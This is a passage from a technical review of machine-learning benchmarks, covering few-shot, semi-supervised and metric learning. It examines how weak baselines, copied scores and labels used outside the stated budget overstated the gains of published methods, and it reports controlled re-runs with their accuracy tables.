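These comparisons mix the choice of how to train the backbone on the base classes with the choice of how to adapt it to the new ones. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* by combining 25 trained networks with up to eight adaptation methods each. They tested every combination on 2,000 five-class, 5-shot tasks from each of nine datasets. The ranking of the training methods hardly depended on the adaptation method, and vice versa, although they counted two methods as consistently ranked if their margins of error overlapped.

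In a comparison of networks with the same 12-layer backbone, all trained on mini-ImageNet, ordinary classification training gave 67.0% accuracy with the nearest-prototype rule. Prototypical Networks, which train for exactly that rule, gave 63.7%. This undercuts the main argument for training on simulated tasks, which is that training should prepare the network for the way it will adapt. With full fine-tuning, the gap nearly closed, at 74.9% and 74.2%.

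Ordinary training pulled ahead of Prototypical Networks as training data increased. When both used the full ImageNet training set of more than a million images and a 50-layer backbone, fine-tuning reached 84.9% accuracy after ordinary training and 78.4% after Prototypical Networks. Adding classes helped much more than adding images of the same classes, and few-shot error fell as a power law in the number of classes. Luo and colleagues suggest that ordinary training benefits because it must distinguish all the classes at once, while a simulated task involves only a few.

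Meta-learning on top of ordinary pretraining did better. FEAT, one such method, reached 76.8% with fine-tuning and the 12-layer backbone, about two points more than ordinary training alone. But IER, which uses no simulated tasks, reached 77.5%. FEAT's gain may be real, but it doesn't show that meta-learning is the only or best way to get it.

Luo and colleagues also found that earlier work on adaptation methods had neglected a baseline, fine-tuning the whole network. Earlier studies had concluded that this leads to severe overfitting when there are only a few examples, and researchers had designed methods that adjust only part of the network. Some papers on those methods used strong backbones for their own results but copied fine-tuning scores from an older benchmark that used weaker ones. Earlier work had also typically used a single learning rate for the whole network. When Luo and colleagues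 tuned separate rates for the backbone and the final layer, plain fine-tuning performed best overall among the adaptation methods, even with very few examples. However, it is much slower than fitting only a final layer.

### The defence of meta-learning

Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, object that Tian and colleagues compared methods that used different architectures, which makes the cause of the difference unclear. Miranda and colleagues compared MAML with ordinary pretraining on 21 benchmarks, using the same architecture and optimiser for both and training every network until it stopped improving. They measured each difference in accuracy as an effect size, d = (μ₁ − μ₂)/s, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average accuracies and s is the standard deviation between tasks. In most of their experiments, one percentage point corresponds to a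 d of about 0.06, and they counted any smaller difference as a tie.

They also measured each benchmark's diversity as the average distance between numerical summaries of its tasks. On the less diverse benchmarks, pretraining won 20 comparisons and MAML 19, with one tie. On the more diverse ones, most of which combine several datasets, pretraining won 6 and MAML 18, with 18 ties. Excluding ties, the average effect size was 0.09 in favour of pretraining on the first group and 0.105 in favour of MAML on the second. Both correspond to less than two percentage points and fall below the 0.2 that statisticians conventionally call small.

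Sixteen of the 42 comparisons on diverse benchmarks use the same dataset, with networks of eight sizes, so the evidence is narrower than the count suggests. Large differences in opposite directions also offset each other in the averages. With the same 12-layer backbone, pretraining led by up to 1.3 standard deviations on textures, while MAML led by up to 1.0 on birds and aircraft. The bird result fits Chen and colleagues' finding that meta-learning does well when the old and new classes are all bird species.

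Luo and colleagues also tested on diverse data, but found that MAML did worse than ordinary training, scoring 73.1% against 74.9% with fine-tuning. The two results are compatible because Luo and colleagues trained MAML only on mini-ImageNet, while Miranda and colleagues also trained it on diverse collections. Miranda and colleagues have shown that pretraining does not always outperform MAML, but they have not reproduced the large gains of the early papers. They also acknowledge that MAML needs more memory and is harder to train.

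### Labels outside the stated budget

All these experiments choose settings on separate classes with plenty of labels, which is reasonable if such classes exist. Other few-shot work tunes on extra labels from the same task that is supposed to have only a few. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, measured how much this matters for language models. These models can learn a task from examples in their prompt, the input text, but their accuracy depends heavily on its wording.

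Perez and colleagues gave nine models five examples each for 41 kinds of factual question, with about 12 candidate prompts for each kind. They chose prompts using only those five examples, predicting each example either from the other four or from those before it. These prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt chosen using held-out labels, the method earlier work had used. They closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. Using up to 40 examples did not consistently improve the results.

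The same problem affected ADAPET, then the leading few-shot method on a set of eight language tasks. Its published average was 77.3 with 32 training examples per task, but the published runs used validation labels to choose when to stop training and what share of words to hide. When Perez and colleagues chose these two settings using only the 32 examples, the average fell to about 73, below the published scores of two older methods, PET (74.1) and iPET (76.8).

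In this experiment, about four points of ADAPET's score depended on labels outside the stated budget. This does not establish that the older methods are better, because Perez and colleagues did not re-run them under the same restriction. They doubt that anyone designed such elaborate methods without looking at validation results, and they recommend counting every label that influenced a method's design or settings as part of its training data.

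### Adapting vision-language models

One of Perez and colleagues' examples was CLIP, a vision-language model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP can classify images without labelled examples by comparing each image's features with those of a text description of each class. Perez and colleagues noticed that CLIP's developers had used ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images to tune the descriptions for that dataset, which added about 5 points to the supposedly label-free accuracy.

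Few-shot methods for CLIP use a few labelled images per class to improve on its zero-shot accuracy. Their success again depended partly on a weak baseline, the linear probe, which trains a new final layer on frozen features. In *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models*, Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues (2023) found that the usual probe averaged 30.4% over 11 datasets with one labelled image per class, far below the 57.7% that CLIP reached with none. The probe started from random weights, so it didn't use what CLIP had learned about the class names. Their improved probe starts from the text descriptions, keeps the scaling from CLIP's training and augments the images, which raised the average to 61.3%.

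Each method then kept the same settings across all 11 datasets and used no validation labels. The improved probe beat most of the specialised adapters, which are small trainable additions to a frozen model. With 16 images per class, it reached 74.4%, level with the best adapter. Adapters beat the probe when their settings were chosen using the target dataset's own test labels, but with settings from another dataset they could fall as much as 21% behind the probe.

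A ban on validation labels could favour methods that need little tuning, so Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues also ran a comparison with equal label budgets. The specialised methods trained on K images per class and used up to four more for validation, while the probe trained on both sets. With K = 1, the probe scored 64.9% and the best specialised method 64.7%. The probe also led slightly at K = 2 and K = 4, but at K = 16 the best specialised method scored 77.1% and the probe 75.0%. That method fine-tunes part of the network, which seems to help once there are enough images.

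Recent work continues to favour simple methods. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues for simple probes on frozen networks. Some adapters blend each class's text description with the average of its labelled images in a tuned ratio. *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* (2026) argues that this ratio does not drive performance. Full fine-tuning of CLIP has had a poor reputation when examples are few, but *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) attributes its failures to the Adam optimiser and reports that plain stochastic gradient descent succeeds.

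Learning rates remain a source of misleading comparisons. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. It warns that LoRA can look weak because the learning rate was too low, and recommends comparing methods at matched rates. Matching rates helps isolate a cause, but it doesn't tune both methods equally, since they may work best at quite different rates. The experiments also cover only one small backbone in detail.

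CLIP may have already learned the test classes during pretraining, in which case a few-shot score mostly reflects that pretraining. *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* (2025) therefore makes CLIP unlearn those classes before testing how well each method learns them from examples.

Specialised methods can still far outperform general-purpose ones when the pretrained model lacks the relevant knowledge. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) tested object detection, which requires locating objects as well as naming them, with ten examples per class. Learning two artificial prompt tokens scored 14.2 on the standard accuracy measure, matching the best of six LoRA configurations. A fine-tuned specialist detector scored 2.5 times as high. On medical images, the general-purpose methods scored at most about 1, while the specialist scored 35.3.

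### Outcomes by condition

In image classification, specialised methods kept a lead mainly where the new classes closely resembled the base classes, where the training data were diverse, or where there were enough labels to spare some for tuning. The lead below is in percentage points over the stronger simple baseline in each test:

| Condition | Specialised method | Lead | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
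| Mini-ImageNet, 5-shot, 4-layer backbone | Relation Networks | +0.2 | Erased |
| Bird species, 1-shot, 18-layer backbone | Matching Networks | +6.5 | Shrunk |
| Trained on mini-ImageNet, tested on birds, 5-shot | Prototypical Networks | −3.6 | Reversed, partly because the baseline adapted more |
| Trained on all of ImageNet, tested on nine other datasets, 5-shot | Prototypical Networks | −6.5 | Reversed |
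| Diverse benchmarks, same architecture | MAML | Just under +2 on average, leaving out ties | Shrunk |
| CLIP, 1 training image per class, validation labels counted | Best of four methods | −0.2 | Erased |
| CLIP, 16 training images per class, validation labels counted | Best of four methods | +2.1 | Shrunk |

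## Controlled re-runs of semi-supervised learning

Careful tuning of the baseline removed most of the label savings reported for one well-known early semi-supervised method on CIFAR-10. Later methods save far more labels when a network is trained from scratch, but their advantage is smaller and less reliable when the network is pretrained.

### How a network learns from unlabelled images

These semi-supervised methods train an ordinary network with an extra term in its loss. The total loss is L + λU, where L measures errors on the labelled images, U depends only on the unlabelled ones, and λ sets the weight of U. The methods differ mainly in how they define U.

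Consistency training assumes that a small distortion does not change what a picture shows. The simplest version, the Π-Model, runs the network on two randomly distorted copies of an unlabelled image and penalises the squared distance between the two predictions. If the network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for one copy and 0.6 and 0.4 for the other, the penalty is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Mean Teacher takes one of the two predictions from a second network, whose weights are a running average of the first network's past weights, because this gives a steadier target. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) looks for the small distortion that changes the prediction most. It adds a tiny random change to the pixels, calculates the direction in which the prediction changes fastest, moves the image a fixed distance in that direction, and penalises the resulting change in the prediction.

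In entropy minimisation, U is the average entropy of the predictions, the term that Dhillon and colleagues added to their few-shot baseline. A prediction of 0.5 and 0.5 has an entropy of 0.69, and one of 0.9 and 0.1 has 0.33. The method can fail because a flexible network can become confident just by bending the boundary between classes around individual points. Oliver and colleagues saw this on a toy problem with two crescent-shaped clusters, where the boundary cut through both.

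In pseudo-labelling, the network predicts a class for each unlabelled image. If the predicted probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, the network trains on the prediction as if it were a true label, even when it is wrong.

### One network and 1,000 trials for every method

Oliver and colleagues compared these methods with a labels-only baseline. All of them used a 28-layer network called WRN-28-2 and the Adam optimiser. An automatic search tried 1,000 settings for each method and for the baseline. The team then replaced the winning settings with simpler ones that worked about as well, and let only the learning rate, the weight λ and settings unique to a method differ between methods. These are the resulting test errors:

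| Training | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 20.26% | 12.83% |
| Pseudo-labels | 17.78% | 7.62% |
| Π-Model | 16.37% | 7.19% |
| Mean Teacher | 15.87% | 5.65% |
| VAT | 13.86% | 5.63% |
| VAT with entropy minimisation | 13.13% | 5.35% |

Every method beat the baseline on both datasets by much more than the scores' margins of error, which were at most 0.6 points, but the gains were often smaller than those published. Laine and Aila reported that the Π-Model cut the error on CIFAR-10 from 34.85% to 12.36%. In the re-run, it fell only from 20.26% to 16.37%. On SVHN, they reported a drop from 19.30% to 4.80%, while the re-run found one from 12.83% to 7.19%.

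The better baseline explains only part of the smaller gain, because the Π-Model itself did worse than in the original paper. The original Mean Teacher paper had the stronger baseline of 20.66%, and that method's gain shrank because its own error rose from 12.31% to 15.87%. Oliver and colleagues note that their network had about half as many parameters as most earlier networks, which may account for some of the difference.

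An earlier paper by Sajjadi and colleagues had already reported a modest gain. Its labels-only baseline had an error of 13.60%, and the Π-Model lowered this to 11.29%.

### What the gains are worth in labels

The formula r^(1/b) turns these errors into label-saving factors. Nobody measured b in these comparisons, so the table shows several values:

| Comparison | b = 1 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.35 | b = 0.2 |
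|---|---|---|---|---|
| Π-Model on CIFAR-10, as first reported | 2.8× | 8.0× | 19× | 180× |
| Π-Model on CIFAR-10, re-run | 1.2× | 1.5× | 1.8× | 2.9× |
| Best method on CIFAR-10, re-run | 1.5× | 2.4× | 3.5× | 8.7× |
| Best method on SVHN, re-run | 2.4× | 5.8× | 12× | 79× |

With b at 0.5, the Π-Model's saving on CIFAR-10 falls from a factor of 8 in the original results to 1.5 in the re-run. To match the Π-Model, the baseline would need an estimated 32,000 labels based on the original figures, but about 6,100 based on the re-run. Combining the re-run's baseline with the Π-Model's originally reported error of 12.36% would give a factor of 2.7, so the better baseline accounts for most of the fall.

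The figures for small b are hard to believe. A factor of 180 extends the baseline's curve far beyond any data that could test it, since CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, or 12.5 times 4,000. But the Π-Model's saving shrinks for every b in the table, and the best method on SVHN still has a saving of at least a factor of 2.4.

### Stronger networks and transfer

Oliver and colleagues also tried to reach similar accuracy without unlabelled images. After much experimentation, they trained a larger network with strong regularisation, called Shake-Shake, on the 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels alone. Its average error was 13.4%, almost level with the best semi-supervised result of 13.13%. They call this comparison unfair, since the networks differ and unlabelled data might have helped the larger one too. Still, the result means that when a semi-supervised method is tested on a new network, its apparent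 gain can come from the network.

Transfer learning did better, with an error of 12.09% and no tuning specific to transfer. The team trained WRN-28-2 on ImageNet images shrunk to CIFAR-10's size, then fine-tuned it on the 4,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images. Because ImageNet contains many of the same animals and vehicles as CIFAR-10, the team removed 252 similar classes and repeated the experiment. The error rose to 12.91%, about level with the best semi-supervised method. Transfer from ImageNet to SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, gave no convincing results.

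Transfer learning from ImageNet uses far more labels in total than semi-supervised learning, because people labelled more than a million ImageNet images. Those labels already exist, so the better choice for a new task depends on whether a similar labelled dataset is available.

### Mismatched images and small validation sets

In the standard experiment, the unlabelled images come from exactly the classes the network has to recognise. In practice they may not, as when someone teaching a network to recognise ten people adds unlabelled photographs of strangers.

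Oliver and colleagues tested what happens when some unlabelled images come from different classes than the labelled ones. They trained networks to distinguish CIFAR-10's six animal classes with 400 labels per class, drew the unlabelled images from four classes, and varied how many of those four were animals. With enough mismatch, adding unlabelled images made the results worse than using none. They did not retune the methods for this experiment, so better settings might have reduced the harm. On SVHN, where the unlabelled images came from the same classes as the labelled ones, the gains from adding more levelled off at about 80,000 images, and the Π-Model and pseudo-labelling got slightly worse beyond that.

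The team also tested how many validation labels it takes to choose between methods. They took networks trained on 1,000 SVHN labels and scored them on ten separate validation sets of each size. With 1,000 validation images, they could tell some of the methods apart, but with 100, the differences between methods were smaller than the chance variation from one validation set to another.

Such a small set could still show that unlabelled data helps. The labels-only baseline and the best method are 7.5 points apart on SVHN. Suppose that on 10% of images one of them is right and the other wrong. The gap measured on 100 shared images would then have a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the better method would almost always come out ahead. The Π-Model and the best method are only 1.8 points apart. If their results differed in this way on 6% of images, the Π-Model would match or beat the best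 method roughly a quarter of the time. A practitioner could therefore justify using some semi-supervised method but would have little basis for choosing which.

### FixMatch and training with 40 labels

*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) combined consistency training with pseudo-labels. The method shows the network a weakly distorted copy of an unlabelled image, shifted slightly and perhaps flipped. If the network assigns its top class a probability of at least 0.95, that class becomes the pseudo-label. The method then trains the network to predict the pseudo-label from a heavily distorted copy of the same image, for example one with altered colours and a patch cut out. Few predictions pass the threshold early in training, so the network learns mostly from labelled images at first and uses more unlabelled images as more predictions pass.

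On CIFAR-10 with only 40 labels, four per class, FixMatch reached an error of 11.39%, compared with 13.13% for Oliver and colleagues' best method, which used 4,000 labels and the same network design. Sohn and colleagues also re-ran earlier semi-supervised methods in their own code, with the same network and training procedure. FixMatch had an error of 5.07% with 250 labels, while Mean Teacher had 9.19% with 4,000. FixMatch therefore needs less than one-sixteenth as many labels to match Mean Teacher's error, and this estimate does not depend on a guess about b.

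FixMatch's main results include no labels-only baseline, and the new training procedure would have improved one. With 4,000 labels, it cut Mean Teacher's error by 42%, from 15.87% in the earlier re-run to 9.19%. The same proportional cut would lower the labels-only error from 20.26% to about 11.7%, close to FixMatch's error with 40 labels. FixMatch would still need only about a hundredth as many labels. This is a rough estimate rather than a comparison with equal tuning, but better tuning of the baseline is unlikely to erase a gain this large.

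FixMatch's lead over its immediate predecessors is much smaller. ReMixMatch, a more complicated method, had an error of 5.44% with 250 CIFAR-10 labels, and it beat FixMatch with 400 and 2,500 labels on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Sohn and colleagues also tested FixMatch with the ReMixMatch component that adjusts predictions so that their mix of classes matches that of the labelled set. This reduced FixMatch's CIFAR-100 error with 400 labels to 40.14%, compared with 44.28% for ReMixMatch.

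Heavy distortion was essential. When the team used weak distortion for both copies, accuracy peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%. Weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, and the choice of optimiser also mattered a lot. Adam did worse than plain gradient descent with momentum, so the 2018 study may have run its 1,000 search trials with an optimiser that made some methods perform worse.

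With very few labels, the result also depends on which images are labeled. When one image per class was chosen at random, FixMatch's accuracy ranged from 49% to 85%. Median accuracy was 78% with the most typical image of each class and 10%, no better than guessing, with unusual images. Finding the typical images required networks trained on all the labels, so a practitioner with only a few labels could not select images this way.

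Sohn and colleagues used the same main settings for every dataset except ImageNet. This makes the reported savings in labels more believable, because a user with 40 labels can adopt those settings without a large validation set.

### Unlabelled images or a pretrained network

*Unlabeled Data or Pre-trained Model* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared methods like FixMatch with CLIP, the vision-language model from the previous section. CLIP was used both without labels and with CoOp and PromptSRC, two methods that learn artificial prompt tokens from a few labelled images. The paper concluded that pretrained models generally do better, except on low-resolution images or classes without clear meaning.

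Their results partly support this. These are accuracies, with the best semi-supervised method in each row:

| Dataset and labels | Semi-supervised | CLIP, no labels | PromptSRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 labels | 88.6% | 79.3% | 86.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | 95.7% | 79.3% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 400 labels | 55.7% | 46.0% | 60.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 labels | 77.4% | 46.0% | 70.1% |
| STL-10, 1,000 labels | 94.8% | 97.4% | 98.6% |

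STL-10 also has ten classes of everyday objects, but its photographs are three times as wide and high as those in CIFAR-10. When Lv and colleagues shrank them to CIFAR-10's size, CLIP's accuracy without labels fell from 97.4% to 83.4%, which supports their explanation that low resolution reduces CLIP's accuracy. On ImageNet, PromptSRC reached 74.0% accuracy with 2% of the labels, and FixMatch reached 71.5% with 10%.

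Lv and colleagues did not tune the methods equally. They copied the semi-supervised scores from earlier papers, in which much smaller networks had learned from scratch. The ImageNet result may also overstate CLIP's performance, because its developers used ImageNet labels to tune its class descriptions. The comparison is still useful for someone choosing between available tools, but it cannot isolate the value of unlabelled images.

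The finding about unclear classes is doubtful. It relies on ImageNet-127, which merges ImageNet's 1,000 classes into broad groups such as "device". All the CLIP, CoOp and PromptSRC scores listed for ImageNet-127 match scores listed for an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, down to the margins of error, which looks like a copying mistake.

The advantage of pretraining was clearest when the unlabelled images came from different classes than the labelled ones. With 100 labelled images per CIFAR-10 class and CIFAR-100 images as the unlabelled data, FixMatch scored 78.9%, and a recent method designed for such mismatches scored 80.1%. PromptSRC, which adapts a pretrained model and uses no unlabelled images, scored 92.3%.

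### Adding unlabelled data to a pretrained network

A practitioner can also combine pretraining with semi-supervised learning. *USB* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested 14 semi-supervised methods, using the same pretrained networks for each, on five image, five text and five audio tasks. It left out CIFAR-10 because the best methods were already nearly as accurate on it as a network trained on all its labels. Unlike the FixMatch paper's main results, the *USB* results include a baseline trained only on the labeled examples.

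On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, a pretrained network had an error of 26.1% without any unlabelled images, compared with 48.9% for FixMatch trained from scratch by Sohn and colleagues. Pretraining therefore helped more than FixMatch did, but using the unlabelled images with FixMatch still lowered the pretrained network's error to 19.5%.

Since Wang and colleagues tested most tasks with two numbers of labels, their results give some label savings directly. The table compares AdaMatch, a relative of FixMatch that adjusts its confidence threshold during training, with a baseline that had two to five times as many labels:

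| Task | AdaMatch error | Labels-only error |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 21.3% with 200 labels | 26.1% with 400 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 5.7% with 20 | 16.9% with 40 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 9.6% with 20 | 13.5% with 100 |
| Questions by topic (Yahoo) | 33.0% with 500 | 33.6% with 2,000 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 48.2% with 250 | 47.0% with 1,000 |
| Tissue images (TissueMNIST) | 57.9% with 80 | 54.1% with 400 |

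AdaMatch won such comparisons on 8 of 13 tasks, though two of the wins were by less than 0.2 points. AdaMatch and two other recent methods also beat the baseline in all 28 tests with equal numbers of labels. FixMatch lost two of the 28, one by only 0.07 points. The older methods were much less reliable. The Π-Model did worse than the baseline in 18 of the 28 tests and Mean Teacher in 14, mostly on text and audio.

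These savings don't count the labels used to choose models. For film reviews, the team trained on as few as 20 labels but used 2,000 more to choose the best version of each model. For most image tasks, they had no validation set and reported the best test score among all checkpoints. The paper's main text also gives no tuning budget for the baseline or the other methods. AdaMatch's largest gains are probably too big for these problems to explain, but the narrow wins could disappear if all the methods were tuned equally.

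### A re-run in which the baseline had more tuning

Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, tested FixMatch and three later methods on CLIP and DINOv2, a large network pretrained on images alone. They chose six datasets on which these networks do poorly without further training, and tested each dataset with two different amounts of labeled data. They reported that fine-tuning on the labeled data alone often matches semi-supervised learning.

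To avoid hidden labels, they chose settings without a labelled validation set. They scored each trained model on unlabelled images by seven criteria, such as how well its predictions agreed with natural clusters in its features, and picked the setting with the best average rank. The chosen setting was on average 2.6 points less accurate than the best one available, compared with 8.9 points for a random choice.

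The table gives average accuracy over the 12 tests, with fine-tuning by either LoRA or AdaptFormer, a type of adapter:

| Network and fine-tuning | Labels only | FixMatch | SoftMatch | Ensemble self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LoRA | 55.7% | 53.7% | 59.7% | 60.5% |
| CLIP, AdaptFormer | 55.5% | 53.7% | 56.3% | 61.0% |
| DINOv2, LoRA | 56.0% | 47.6% | 50.2% | 61.2% |
| DINOv2, AdaptFormer | 51.6% | 47.7% | 48.5% | 61.5% |

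FixMatch did worse than the baseline in all four rows. SoftMatch, which gives uncertain pseudo-labels less weight instead of discarding them, did better than the baseline on CLIP but worse on DINOv2. The two methods left out of the table, FlexMatch and FineSSL, beat the baseline in one of eight comparisons, by half a point. The summary fits most of the averages, but not SoftMatch on CLIP.

This time the tuning favoured the baseline. With LoRA, the search ranges allow up to 24 combinations of settings for the labels-only baseline and three for each semi-supervised method. The baseline also trained for 50 passes through the data, and the other methods for 30. The extra tuning probably mattered, because the baseline was very sensitive to its settings. On CLIP with LoRA, a random setting from its range gave the baseline an average accuracy of 37%, compared with 56% after tuning. For SoftMatch,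 the figures were 54% and 60%.

The averages also depend heavily on KITTI, a dataset of photographs taken from cars. The network has to judge distance in them. With DINOv2, LoRA and ten labels per class, the baseline scored 71.7% on KITTI and SoftMatch scored 27.9%. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues restricted the baseline to the LoRA size that the semi-supervised methods used, and it scored 54.0%. Without KITTI, SoftMatch's average deficit on DINOv2 with LoRA shrinks from 5.9 points to 0.7, and SoftMatch is ahead in the other three rows. On aerial photographs with one label per class, SoftMatch raised CLIP's accuracy with LoRA from 59.5% to 78.7%.

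The ensemble method in the last column is the authors' proposal. It fine-tunes CLIP and DINOv2 on the labels, each with both LoRA and AdaptFormer, and the four models vote on every unlabelled image. A fresh copy of one network then trains on the votes. This beat the labels-only baseline by 5 to 10 points, but the final model also learns from a second pretrained network, which the baseline did not use. When only one pretrained network supplied the votes, the gain was between 0.7 and 6.3 points. Some of that gain may come from combining two models rather than from the unlabelled images, and the main comparison has no labels-only ensemble to separate these effects.

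## Controlled re-runs of metric learning

Many metric-learning papers reported more than twice the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training objective from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) tested old and new losses with the same network and tuning budget. The contrastive loss scored highest on photographs of birds and came within four points of the best loss on cars and products for sale.

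### Two losses from 2006 and the retrieval test

A metric-learning network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Many of the methods differ only in the loss. The contrastive loss works on pairs. If d_p is the distance between two images of one class and d_n the distance between two images of different classes, the loss is

[d_p − m₁]₊ + [m₂ − d_n]₊

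where [z]₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Training pulls images of one class together until they are within m₁ of each other (many implementations use 0), and it pushes images of different classes apart until they are m₂ apart.

The triplet loss compares two distances. It takes an anchor image, another image of the same class at distance d_ap and an image of a different class at distance d_an:

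[d_ap − d_an + m]₊

The triplet loss is zero once the image from a different class is at least a margin m farther from the anchor than the image from the same class.

Suppose two photographs of one sparrow species are 0.5 apart, and a photograph of a finch is 0.7 from the first. With m₁ = 0 and m₂ = 1, the contrastive loss is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. With m = 0.1, the triplet loss is 0, because 0.5 − 0.7 + 0.1 is negative, so these three images no longer affect training. With m = 1, the triplet loss is 0.8, so training keeps moving the images even though the first sparrow photograph is already closer to the second than to the finch.

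Researchers usually train a model on half the classes of a dataset and test it on the other half, following Song, Xiang and colleagues (2015) in *Deep Metric Learning via Lifted Structured Feature Embedding*. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class.

Most papers use the same three datasets. CUB200, the collection of bird species from the few-shot experiments, is split here into 100 species for training and 100 for testing. Cars196 has 16,185 photographs of 196 kinds of car. Stanford Online Products has 120,053 photographs of 22,634 products from eBay, about five of each.

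### How a weak baseline spread

Many of the low scores for the two old losses, contrastive and triplet, seem to originate with Song and colleagues. Their new loss, lifted structure, uses every pair of images in a batch, the group of images in one training step. Their contrastive baseline used only 64 of the 8,128 pairs in each batch of 128 images, and their triplet baseline used 40 triplets from 120 images. The comparison was reasonable because using the whole batch was the point of their proposal, but it could not show whether the new formula would beat the old ones if all of them used the same pairs.

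The contrastive baseline scored 26.4% on CUB200, 21.7% on Cars196 and 42% on Stanford Online Products. Musgrave and colleagues tested the same type of network, GoogLeNet, after pretraining on ImageNet but before any metric learning, and got 41.1%, 33.9% and 45.2%. Training with the contrastive loss had apparently made the network less accurate. A difference in embedding size may explain a few points of the gap, but is unlikely to explain the nearly 15 points on CUB200.

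Later papers copied old scores for baseline losses. The online supplement to *A Metric Learning Reality Check* lists what 11 papers reported for the contrastive loss. Four of them repeat the scores from Song and colleagues, the most recent in 2019, and three more share another set of low scores, including 27.2% on CUB200. A 2019 paper that ran the loss itself got 55.0% on CUB200 and 72.2% on Cars196. Similarly, one paper reported 55.9% for the triplet loss on CUB200 in 2018, yet three papers from 2018 and 2019 gave 35.9%.

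Musgrave and colleagues also fault Song and colleagues for setting the triplet margin m to 1. The best values in Musgrave and colleagues' own searches were between 0.05 and 0.14. This is a less clear fault than the unused pairs, because the two margins are on different scales. Musgrave and colleagues fixed the length of every embedding at 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. Song and colleagues squared the distances in their formula. They also did not fix the lengths, according to *Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms* (Fehérvári, Ravichandran and Appalaraju, 2019). A network that can lengthen its embeddings can satisfy a margin of 1 much more easily.

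Other changes raised the scores of new methods without having anything to do with the loss. The supplement names the papers:

- **Network:** A 2017 paper used ResNet-50 and compared itself only with methods that used GoogLeNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet-50 is already 7.6 points better on CUB200.
- **Embedding size:** A 2019 paper used 512 or 1,536 numbers per image, while five of its six competitors used 64.
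- **Cropping:** Four papers described a simple random crop of the training images, but their code also varied the size and shape of the crop.
- **Frozen parameters:** The code for another 2019 result kept part of the pretrained network fixed, which added about two points on CUB200. The paper did not mention it.

None of the listed papers used a validation set. Most checked test accuracy at intervals during training and reported the best checkpoint, which inflated their scores.

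### Thirteen losses with one tuning budget

Musgrave and colleagues tested 13 losses, including one both with and without mining, which selects the most informative pairs in a batch. Every method used the same pretrained network, BN-Inception, with the same cropping and optimiser. They ran 50 rounds of Bayesian optimisation for each method on each dataset, an automatic search in which earlier results guide the choice of new settings.

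They split the training classes into four parts. In each round they trained four networks, each on three parts, and validated each on the fourth, so the validation classes were also new to the network. Over the whole search they trained 3 × 14 × 50 × 4 = 8,400 networks. They then trained each method ten more times with its best settings and averaged the test results.

Each network produces an embedding of 128 numbers. For the scores below, the team joined the four networks' embeddings into a single embedding of 512 numbers, which makes each method a small ensemble. The margins of error are between 0.1 and 0.5 points.

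| Method | Year | CUB200 | Cars196 | Stanford Online Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network only | | 51.1% | 46.9% | 50.7% |
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2% | 79.1% | 72.7% |
| Margin | 2017 | 63.6% | 81.2% | 71.0% |
| Normalised softmax | 2017 | 65.7% | 83.2% | 75.7% |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3% | 85.5% | 75.8% |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5% | 85.4% | 76.2% |
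| Multi-similarity | 2019 | 65.0% | 85.1% | 74.5% |
| Multi-similarity with mining | 2019 | 67.7% | 83.7% | 75.1% |

The gain over the contrastive loss disappeared on CUB200 and shrank to 3.7 points on Cars196 and 3.1 on Stanford Online Products. Of the 12 newer entries, 8 beat the contrastive loss on Cars196 and 9 did on Stanford Online Products, so the remaining gains are not due to one lucky entry.

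Musgrave and colleagues call the field's progress "marginal at best". That fits the bird dataset, CUB200, but is too harsh for the car dataset, Cars196, where the error fell by a fifth, from 18.2% to 14.5%. They also report MAP@R, a stricter score than top-1 accuracy because it measures whether all the images of the query's class rank first, not just whether the nearest image is right. On Cars196, the best loss scored 28.1 on MAP@R and the contrastive loss 24.9, a relative gain of 13%, compared with 5% for top-1 accuracy. On CUB200 the two were still tied. Even so, the contrastive loss, which dates from 2006, accounted for 90% of the improvement over the pretrained network on Cars196 and 88% on Stanford Online Products.

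Plain classification accounted for much of the rest. Normalised softmax, like the cosine baseline in the few-shot re-runs, trains an ordinary classifier whose scores depend only on the angles between vectors. The best method beat normalised softmax by only 2.4 points on Cars196 and 0.5 on Stanford Online Products.

If the exponent b is 0.5, which nobody measured here, the label-saving factor of the best loss over the contrastive loss is 1.6 on Cars196 and 1.3 on Stanford Online Products. On Cars196, comparing the same CosFace score with the copied baseline of 21.7% would have given a factor of 29.

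### Batch size, learning rate and search space

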